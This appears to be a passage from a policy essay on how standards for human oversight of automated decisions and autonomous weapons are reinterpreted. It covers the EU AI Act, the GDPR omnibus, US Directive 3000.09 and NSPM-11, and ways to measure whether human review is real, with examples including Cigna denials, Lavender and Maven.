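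Ministers do not appear to have used the power in Article 22D by early December 2026. Other regulations from that year order the ICO to write a code of practice, but Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* explains that they were made under section 124A of the Data Protection Act 2018, not Article 22D. They followed the negative procedure, under which regulations stand unless either House objects, according to UK Parliament's *Code of Practice on Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making Regulations 2026* (2026). The code will be non-binding and the ICO will have discretion over its contents, according to a summary of committee correspondence by Beyond the Vote (2026). The ICO was collecting evidence on AI agents for the code until 20 November, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026).

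Regulations under Article 22D would be hard to classify as either reinterpretation or amendment. Like a reinterpretation, they could change the meaning of Article 22A without changing its wording. But Parliament has authorised such changes in advance and would vote on each use of the power, and the result would be a dated, published and binding instrument. "Authorised lawmaking" seems a more accurate term. A minister who used the power would not be misreading anything, so a critic of the outcome should object to the breadth of the power.

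For police work, regulations may amend the definition itself, in section 50A of the 2018 Act, so a reader of that section could see the change, whereas a reader of Article 22A might have to find a separate instrument.

### Article 14 and the people who write its tests

The effective oversight that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires comes down to five abilities. Providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or have them developed, must design them so that overseers can:

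- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure

All five apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". They also concern what overseers are able to do, so a system can comply even if nobody ever overrides it. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

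Only one part of Article 14 resembles a precise rule. If a system identifies someone remotely by their face or another bodily feature, the user may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply to police, border and asylum authorities where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

The rest needs tests, which will come mainly from harmonised standards. The European Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them in 2023. Experts nominated by national standards bodies, many of whom work for companies, draft the texts in a joint committee, and the national bodies vote on them. If the Commission accepts a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Providers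 may choose another method, but would have to show that it works.

A demanding standard might require a provider to show typical users a set of outputs, some of them wrong, and measure how many errors they catch, while a weak one might require only a page in the manual that warns about automation bias. A later edition could replace the first requirement with the second without any change to the text of Article 14. Comparing editions may cost money, because standards organisations usually sell their texts.

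The Commission has two other ways to influence the tests. It can adopt "common specifications" if suitable standards fail to appear, and these create the same presumption. It must also issue guidelines on how to apply the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. National authorities will probably follow these guidelines when they inspect a product.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 14 would have applied from 2 August 2026 to systems in areas such as recruitment and credit, and a year later to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The standards were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The postponed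 dates are 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. IAPP's *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* listed 1 August 2026 as the date the changes would enter into force, one day before the original duties would have begun.

### The digital omnibus, a change proposed in the open

The delay is part of a wider package, the "digital omnibus", which the Commission presented as a way to cut businesses' compliance costs. The package would also rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR, replacing the present right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

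The proposal would also reverse part of the 2018 guidelines. Article 22 permits a solely automated decision if it is "necessary" for a contract. The authorities wrote in the guidelines that automation is not necessary if other effective and less intrusive means exist, although they accepted that a firm with tens of thousands of job applicants might need software to make a shortlist. Under the Commission's text, a company could use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

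Regulators gave "necessary" its strict meaning by issuing guidance, but the Commission has to persuade two legislative bodies to loosen it. Opponents could see the old and new wording side by side and lobby against the change before it took effect. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, published by a campaign site, counts more than 1,000 amendments from members of the European Parliament to the GDPR changes and scores the political groups on them.

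Governments seem to have resisted early. The Council's first compromise text, circulated on 20 February 2026, appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026), and now has to negotiate with the Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Article 22 keeps its 2016 wording until they agree on a text and it takes effect.

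If legislators drop the change, defenders of the 2018 guidelines may argue that the legislators have endorsed the strict reading of "necessary". The evidence for that would be weak, since legislators abandon proposals for many reasons, including lack of time. If legislators adopt the change, the same authorities will interpret the new text. Truth on the Market says these authorities have already stretched the GDPR into a "law of everything", and predicted that they would read any new exemptions just as narrowly.

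## Tracing reinterpretation by militaries

Armed forces write many of their own standards for human control, then interpret and apply them mostly in private. Anyone who suspects that a military has reinterpreted a standard will find few court judgments or guidance notes to compare, and must usually rely on successive editions of a directive, statements to diplomats and reporters, and the little that becomes public about how crews use a weapon.

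The US Department of Defense has left an unusually full public record, including the 2012 and 2023 editions of Directive 3000.09. In June 2026 the president ordered another revision.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The core requirement of the U.S. Department of Defense directive is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to "allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" about the use of force. The department counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected.

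The core sentence requires weapons to be designed to leave room for human judgment. It does not specify when anyone must exercise that judgment, so it does not require a human to approve each attack, though it is easily read that way. Because it mentions commanders as well as operators, the judgment can come from someone far from the controls. The directive also defines an autonomous weapon as one that attacks without further human approval, and its procedure for approving such weapons would serve no purpose if the core sentence prohibited them. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 edition, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

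The directive also requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask an operator for more input. A commander who releases a drone over a stretch of coast for two hours could meet all these requirements without seeing a target.

American diplomats have explained "appropriate" in much the same way. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) recounts that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations described the phrase as deliberately vague. A US working paper for the Geneva expert group in August 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term because its requirements can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. The paper identified the key issue as whether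 machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators.

Both explanations came years after the first edition, so they are only indirect evidence of what its drafters meant in 2012. They are better evidence for the 2023 edition, because its drafters kept the phrase knowing how the government had explained it abroad. An official who argues today that a commander's decision at release can be enough is therefore not departing from the baseline.

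### What changed in 2023

Horowitz called the 2023 edition "not a major policy change". According to Breaking Defense, he described the edits as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and said they came when they did because the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive inadequate, agreed that the new edition did not radically change the policy.

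The core sentence changed only from "shall" to "will" between the U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 edition and its successor. But several nearby provisions that affect what the sentence means in practice also changed.

| Provision | 2012 | 2023 | Effect on human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment that senior reviewers look for before development | Judgment in the use of force | Judgment in the expected "planning and employment processes" | Clearer that planning counts |
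| "Target selection" | Determining that a target is to be engaged | Identifying a target for engagement | Unclear |
| "Specific target group" | Not defined | A discrete group, not a type such as one model of tank | Stricter |
| Semi-autonomous weapon on a drone that loses contact | Design must prevent it from choosing new targets | No separate rule | Possibly looser |
| Supervised defensive weapons that skip senior review | Those that protect crewed bases and platforms | Also those that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Looser |
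| Modified versions of approved autonomous weapons | No separate rule | New senior review if they differ substantially | Stricter |
| Waiver in urgent cases | Cannot cover legal review | No such exception | Possibly looser |

The change to the definition of "target selection" matters because whether a weapon is semi-autonomous depends on who selects the target. In 2012 selecting meant deciding that the military would attack something. Since 2023 it has meant identifying something for attack, which could be a smaller step. An operator who confirms that a shape on a screen is a tank has arguably identified it without deciding whether to destroy it. But the new definition could also cover more machines, because software that identifies targets for engagement would now be selecting them. The directive gives no example that settles which reading is right.

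The 2023 edition drops the rule on lost contact and instead exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function" as autonomous ones. A drone intended to find its own targets when jammed would fail under either edition. A drone that could do so only through a fault or a feature that nobody planned to use would have broken the 2012 rule but might pass the 2023 one. Jamming makes this difference a practical concern. Just Security describes a Russian drone, the V2U, that can reportedly find and attack targets where radio control does not work.

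Other edits are less alarming than they look. The 2023 drafters removed the word "human" from "human operator" throughout the definitions, but software still cannot be the operator, because both editions define an operator as a person. The missing exception for legal review probably has little effect, because another paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews and the waiver does not cover that paragraph.

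"Clarification" fairly describes the change to the core sentence. It describes the new exemption less fairly, because that exemption removed the need for a senior decision on a whole group of defensive weapons. None of this was reinterpretation, since the department changed the text openly. But someone who trusted the official description and checked only the sentence on human judgment would have missed most of the changes.

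### "Always in the loop"

In June 2026 an unnamed Defense Department official told the news site NOTUS that the military ensures a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". The official also said that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

A human is "in the loop" if the weapon waits for that person's approval, and "on the loop" if it acts unless the person stops it. Neither phrase appears in either edition of the directive. The department's category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons roughly corresponds to a human on the loop, and the directive exempts some of these weapons from senior review when they defend a base against a barrage too fast for individual approvals. The official's statement therefore misdescribes the directive, at least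 if its words have their usual meaning.

The official may have meant only that an operator always switches the weapon on. That would fit the directive, but the assurance would then also be true of a drone that hunted for targets on its own for hours afterwards.

A senator who took the assurance literally would believe that American policy already requires a person to approve every attack. If the department later fielded an offensive weapon that chose its own targets, it would break the assurance but could still comply with the directive. It would not have to amend anything or notify Congress, and officials could withdraw the assurance by no longer repeating it.

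The statement could also be the start of a stricter reading. The 2023 edition directs the under secretary of defense for policy to issue guidance on implementing the directive. If that guidance required approval for each engagement, it would be a reinterpretation. No such guidance appears to be public. Until some is, the statement is better evidence of what the department wants people to believe about its practice than of what it requires of its personnel.

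### Changing the rules by classifying a weapon

The directive's definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets, and semi-autonomous if its users intend it to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that can select and engage targets on its own, but whose crews always choose the target, meets both definitions. The exemption from senior review depends on how the weapon is meant to be used, not on what it can do, so this drone can be exempt.

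Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones show how the categories of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons overlap. According to Just Security, the drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a swarm. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to attack or abort. The drones could therefore be autonomous weapons, but they reportedly operate as semi-autonomous ones because of how Anduril set them up and the procedures their crews follow. Just Security adds that some weapons are semi-autonomous rather than autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

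The directive has accepted this kind of classification since 2012. It counts some missiles that lock on to a target after launch as semi-autonomous, even though the missile can't verify that it has found the ship its crew intended to hit. They qualify because of the crew's tactics, such as firing when no other ship is likely to be in the seeker's view.

A weapon's classification affects who reviews it. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. They check whether its design allows appropriate human judgment, whether it stays within the intended time and area, and whether it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. A semi-autonomous weapon goes through ordinary procurement. The human judgment requirement still applies, but no senior panel has to verify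 that the weapon complies.

Suppose the army buys a drone as a semi-autonomous weapon, with a manual that tells crews to pick each target. Two years later, a new manual lets them assign the drone an area and leave it to find armoured vehicles there. Neither the drone nor the directive has changed. The directive guards against this by requiring commanders to get senior approval before using a weapon outside the exempt categories. But if the army's lawyers describe the vehicles in the area as one "specific target group", they can argue that operators still select the targets and that no approval is needed.

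The 2023 glossary rules out the crudest version of that argument. A general class of targets, or a type such as a particular model of tank, "does not constitute a specific target group". Under the 2012 edition, the Pentagon could have exempted a tank-hunting drone by interpretation alone, but now it would first have to edit the glossary. The glossary explicitly excludes broad classes, although Just Security only infers from the repeated word "particular" in the examples that they might not qualify.

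In one of the harder cases, described in Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to hide. If the scattered tanks are still a "discrete group", the drones may look for them one by one and remain semi-autonomous. If the group ended when the formation broke up, the drones are now choosing targets for themselves. Both readings are plausible, and the choice between them determines whether the swarm needed senior approval before it was built.

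The military services seem to make the first decision on how to classify a weapon. A Pentagon working group can advise them on whether a review is necessary, but only if they ask. Since 2023, procurement guidance has had to require a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt. Those records would probably be the best evidence of reclassification, but they are hard to obtain. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about reviews under the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on any particular weapon. An outsider may learn of a reclassification only when a manufacturer advertises a new capability or someone finds a wreck on a battlefield.

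### Software that proposes the targets

A person can also lose influence over an attack before any weapon is involved. The 2023 edition of the directive expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, which the 2012 edition's list of exclusions did not mention. Planning software that ranks buildings to strike would therefore usually fall outside the directive. An operator who picks a building from the software's list has "selected" the target, even if the operator knows nothing else about it.

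The US military used AI software widely to plan strikes in the 2026 war with Iran, according to Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. In response, the House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would have the Pentagon set or revise guidelines for AI that supports or materially influences decisions on using force, including planning, target development and recommendations to engage. Clark called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further by proposing to treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right.

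Under the CSIS proposal, the core sentence could require more of people without being reworded. If the weapon includes the software that draws up the list, the weapon's design must also allow human judgment in drawing up the list, and a last-minute choice among the software's suggestions might no longer be enough.

### The revision that the president ordered

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) on 5 June 2026. It gives the "Secretary of War", the administration's name for the secretary of defense, 90 days (until 3 September) to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a review every year after that. The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so it helps to search for the new edition under both names.

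The memorandum indicates a direction for the directive without prescribing new wording. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adopt only AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon could meet that definition if someone watched it make a mistake and corrected it afterwards. "Human judgment" does not appear in the memorandum, and "appropriate human oversight" appears only in a complaint that America's competitors neglect it.

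NSPM-11 also rescinded the Biden administration's national security memorandum on AI and "associated guidance". That guidance presumably includes a 2024 framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove a human from the loop in steps critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. If so, the administration openly repealed one of the few official American texts that required a human in the loop, in the same month that the Pentagon official told NOTUS a human had always been in the loop.

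In a letter dated 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, questioned whether a 90-day revision left enough time to analyse the risks to American troops, and asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he wanted answers by 26 June. The secretary's office had not replied when he spoke to NOTUS the following week.

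The department does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It has meanwhile been setting up a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November with target dates for guidance to the armed forces, for robotics careers and for nominating a commander, but mentions no new edition of the directive. This is weak evidence that no new edition exists, since a different office issues the directive. The department could also have finished a text without releasing it, although it released both earlier editions. The January 2023 edition is still the public standard for now.

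The annual review may matter more than the next edition. CSIS notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle tied to advances in AI. Officials who can amend the text every year have less reason to stretch the meaning of its existing wording, and each amendment produces a new edition that can be compared with earlier ones. But small annual edits are easy to overlook, and the definitions could change substantially over five years while the sentence on human judgment stayed the same. Comparing each new edition with the 2012 edition, as well as the previous year's, would make the cumulative change easier to see.

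### The Senate's use of the phrase

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Its draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027, completed on 10 June, would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise" such judgment, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). This is more demanding than the directive, which only requires weapons to be designed to allow judgment. A commander who had the opportunity to exercise judgment but didn't would fail to meet the draft's requirement, even if the weapon was designed to allow it.

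The draft also refers to "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision with that aim. Requiring human responsibility is different from requiring human judgment, because a commander can be answerable for an attack that a machine chose.

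NOTUS observes that the bill does not spell out what appropriate judgment would look like. Liang gives the committee more credit, because the draft lists things a system must have:

- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene or terminate
- fail-safes that allow manual control
- monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic behind target selection

Both descriptions are accurate. The list is fairly concrete about the surrounding duties but leaves open how much a person has to think about an attack, and when. The records could prove the most useful item because they would let an investigator reconstruct which decisions the machine made and which were left to the human.

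A statute would also stop the department from rewriting the phrase on its own, although courts would seldom get a suitable case on what the phrase means. Courts often presume that legislators who borrow an established phrase also borrow its established meaning. Government lawyers could therefore cite the 2018 Geneva paper as evidence that Congress had chosen a flexible term, although the word "exercise" and the added list would count against them.

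The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version in July because of the war in Iran, and the House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). The House text gives the Pentagon more discretion over autonomous weapons, so the Senate's wording could be dropped in negotiations between the chambers. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong AI safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The watchdog group POGO has described the bill as "almost done".

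### Britain, Australia and China

Among other governments, Britain has set out what human control means in its definition of an autonomous weapon, Australia in its account of how armies control force, and China in a list of what makes a weapon unacceptable.

In its 2017 doctrine, the British military promised that weapons would always be under human control and said Britain had no intention of developing fully autonomous ones. But it defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which no weapon of the time could do. The pledge therefore ruled out almost nothing that could be built then. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised the definition for differing from those of other governments. In its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence adopted the standard of "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons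 that identify, select and attack targets. It said this could mean supervising a system in real time or controlling it through limits set in advance.

Britain's change from "always under human control" to "context-appropriate human involvement" may not have weakened the requirement in practice, though it sounds as if it did. Under the old definition, Britain could already class a weapon that chose its own targets as merely automated and count it as controlled. The newer wording at least applies openly to such weapons and acknowledges that the human's part may be over before the attack begins.

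Since 2019, Australia has publicly interpreted human control as something exercised across a weapon's lifecycle. That year it gave the Geneva group a paper on its "system of control", which treats control as the combined effect of legal reviews, design, testing, training, rules of engagement and orders for a particular mission, so no single step has to meet the whole requirement. If Australia argues in 2030 that careful testing helps to satisfy a duty of human control, critics may still object, but the argument will not be new.

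In 2018 China proposed five characteristics that define lethal autonomous weapons. Such a weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention or control throughout its task, cannot be terminated once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. In a 2022 paper China used essentially the same list to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. The paper added a category of acceptable ones, which must always remain under human control and which people must be able to suspend at any time.

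The five characteristics barely changed between the two papers, but they serve a different purpose in the second. In 2018, a weapon that lacked any one of them was arguably not a lethal autonomous weapon. Since 2022, the same weapon can count as autonomous and must meet conditions on control and suspension to be acceptable, which formally requires more of humans.

These formulations lead to different treatment of the Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s. It is arguably autonomous under the American definition, according to Just Security. "Any radar that transmits" describes a type of target rather than a specific group, so the United States would have to put such a weapon through senior review before fielding it for attack. Britain could accept it if people had set suitable limits on its area of operation and flight time. Australia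 would look at everything from the weapon's legal review to the mission orders.

China's answer is harder to predict, because a drone of this kind could fall between the acceptable and unacceptable categories in China's 2022 paper. The drone does not learn as it flies, so it is outside the unacceptable category if a weapon must have all five characteristics to belong there. If its crew could not call it back after launch, it would also be outside the acceptable category, because nobody could suspend it. A Chinese official could later place such a weapon in either category without changing the paper's text.

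## Measuring whether human review still meets the standard

Human review can become less thorough without a court ruling, new guidance or a new edition of a directive. At the benefits agency, no manager announced that a caseworker could decide a hundred refusals at once. To show that the caseworkers now do less, an investigator has to measure their work and preferably compare it with what they did when the agency adopted the rule.

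Four measures cover most of what the investigator needs:

- Time per decision is how long a reviewer spends on one case before accepting or rejecting the recommendation.
- The override rate is the share of all recommendations that reviewers reject or change.
- The detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch. Testers estimate it with planted errors, which are recommendations they know to be wrong and slip in among the ordinary ones.
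- Freedom to refuse is whether a reviewer can reject a recommendation, or stop to ask for more information, without a penalty.

The first two usually come from a system's logs, if it keeps any. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a checklist for recruitment software, covers how the system logs overrides and whether people can override it outside a few predefined cases. If they can't, a low override rate may reflect the software's design rather than the reviewers' attention.

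### An invented example

In a hypothetical benefits office, six reviewers each work eight hours a day and together handle 8,640 recommended refusals, which gives them 20 seconds per case if they take no breaks. Logged overrides come to 1% of the recommendations, or about 86 a day.

Suppose a tenth of the recommendations are wrong, which makes 864 errors a day. Even if every override corrected an error, the reviewers would catch only a tenth of them. They probably catch fewer, because some overrides will reject recommendations that were correct. The general formula is:

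override rate = error rate × detection rate + (1 − error rate) × false override rate

The false override rate is the share of correct recommendations that reviewers reject. At least three quite different situations would produce the same figure in the office's logs:

| Situation (invented) | Error rate | Detection rate | False override rate | Override rate | Wrongful refusals a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
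| Weak review | 10% | 10% | 0% | 1% | 778 |
| Overrides at random | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 855 |
| Careful review of a good system | 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 1% | 9 |

A low override rate can therefore occur whether review is excellent or useless. To tell which, the office needs a separate estimate of the error rate. It could ask experienced caseworkers to decide a random sample of cases from scratch, without seeing the recommendations. At five minutes each, 500 cases would take about 42 hours, less than one day's work for the six reviewers.

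### Planting errors

The office can also directly measure how often reviewers catch wrong refusals. A tester takes old cases in which a full review found the refusal wrong, changes the names, and adds them to the queue. The tester then records how many the reviewers catch and makes sure no letters go out for these cases.

If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the detection rate is 60%, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from roughly 46% to 72%. Catching 120 of 200 would narrow the interval to about 53% to 67%. A fall from 60% to 50% between two tests of 50 cases could easily be due to chance.

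The formula can reveal a bad test. If reviewers really catch 60% of errors and override only 1% of cases, errors can make up at most 1.7% of recommendations. If the random sample shows an error rate of 10%, the planted errors were probably easier to spot than real ones, or the reviewers recognised them and took more care.

This method needs cases with a known right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that oversight under Article 14 must also protect fundamental rights, and uses fairness in hiring as an example. A software provider may define fairness statistically, while EU non-discrimination law relies more on context and judicial intuition. People then disagree about what the unbiased decision would have been, which can make it hard to tell whether the software unduly influenced an overseer. The benefits office could safely plant a case in which the software misread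 a claimant's savings, but a case in which illness might excuse a missed appointment would be a poor test because reviewers could reasonably disagree about the right decision.

### Seconds per insurance claim

Time per decision can show only that review was inadequate, not that it was good, because a reviewer can stare at a file for an hour without thinking about it.

Cigna, a large US health insurer, is probably the clearest documented case of too little time spent on review. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. According to former employees, an algorithm flagged mismatches between diagnoses and tests, and doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing patient records; one former doctor said that 50 denials took ten seconds.

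The numbers came from company documents, and several of the people who described the process were anonymous. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings and rejected the description of doctors denying claims without examining them. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials took 100 hours in total. Even if the time per claim varied widely, the doctors could have spent five minutes on at most 1,200 of them.

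Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. A former Cigna official who helped conceive the system recalled thinking that it might fall into a "legal gray zone", and said the company's lawyers approved it. If that account is right, Cigna privately adopted an interpretation of "review" more than a decade before the public learned of it. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law. The Hospitalist reports that two Cigna members have since sued in California over that state's requirement of a "thorough, fair, and objective" review.

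Appeals offer another check on such a system. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal these denials, so most errors would go undetected. A congressional letter covered by ProPublica cited a reversal rate of about 80% for a different group of Cigna denials, those for procedures that need advance approval. Reversal rates tend to overstate how often an insurer is wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

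### Twenty seconds per target

The evidence about Lavender, software the Israeli military has used in Gaza, is much thinner. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the army had given officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists of suspected militants. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes one source who estimated spending about "20 seconds" on each target, to make sure the target was male. This was one anonymous person's estimate of their own habits, so it cannot serve as an average for the army.

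The Israeli military, the IDF, told the Guardian that Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence and did not contain a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. This does not strictly contradict the source's account of how long reviews took, because the source described a habit and the military described its rules. Logs of how long analysts kept each file open would help establish the length of the reviews, but outsiders don't have them.

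Ynetnews also cites unnamed sources as saying that an intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's output and found it 90% accurate. If so, about one in ten of the people it marked was marked wrongly. Checking that the target is male would detect none of the men whom the software had mistaken for militants, no matter how carefully the officer did it or how long it took.

### A thousand targets in a day

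The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Maven Smart System, the software that helped, combines intelligence from many sources on one screen and suggests which weapon to use against a target, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets hit in the first 38 days. That is an average of about 342 a day, and the first day's total was about three times as high.

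Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets gives 86 seconds per target, but this is not the review time, because people work in parallel. Twenty reviewers handling different targets around the clock would have had 29 minutes for each one, and 200 would have had nearly five hours. Planners may also have vetted many of the targets before the war. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the number of reviewers or the time they spent per target.

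CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Human attention per target need not have fallen a hundredfold, because software can take over data gathering. Drew Cukor, the founding director of the Maven project, said that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If those percentages are right and software did all the gathering, 60 people could do the analysis that 2,000 used to do. The cell had a third of that number, but Cukor was recalling the percentages in an interview, so the comparison is only rough.

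Officials and critics disagree about how much human review took place, and none of the three sources cited here gives a time per target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI could turn work that once took hours or days into seconds (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (Global Security Review, 2026) lists the idea that people approve strikes in seconds among the persistent misunderstandings of the war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators' time to review intelligence was "exceedingly small".

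On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon has not released its findings. In March, officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error and not new technology, as Klare notes. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who agreed. O'Connor cites later reports of outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

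*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter openly hostile to the administration, summarises a more detailed account from a Bloomberg investigation. Staff reportedly used Maven to cut vetting from hours to minutes, and some expected it to flag outdated intelligence. An analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it.

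If this account is correct, a reviewer could have studied the target's file for an hour and still approved the strike, because the file was wrong. Testers could look for this weakness in an exercise by including a site whose file predates a change visible in satellite images, then seeing whether anyone checks a newer image.

### Experiments on overseers

Automation bias takes two main forms. People may follow a wrong recommendation, or they may miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The staff who reportedly relied on Maven to catch stale intelligence would be an example of the second. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

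In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. He warned that the policies could make faulty algorithms look legitimate, and wanted agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before relying on it. While the AI Act was still a draft, Walter (2023) similarly argued that human overseers should be used only where they have proven effective. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn, over several rounds, to disregard poor recommendations, even when the algorithm was explained to them, but it also mentions child welfare experts who did correct erroneous advice.

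The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the larger experiments, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a game that tested whether they would repay money. The professionals earned more if they chose well.

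The researchers assigned 460 of the professionals to decide alone, 474 to get advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 to get advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. They told the last group that relying on the AI could lead to discrimination.

The warning did not help much. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women, while those who used the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but did not reduce the nationality bias.

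Yet the professionals did not follow the AI closely. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

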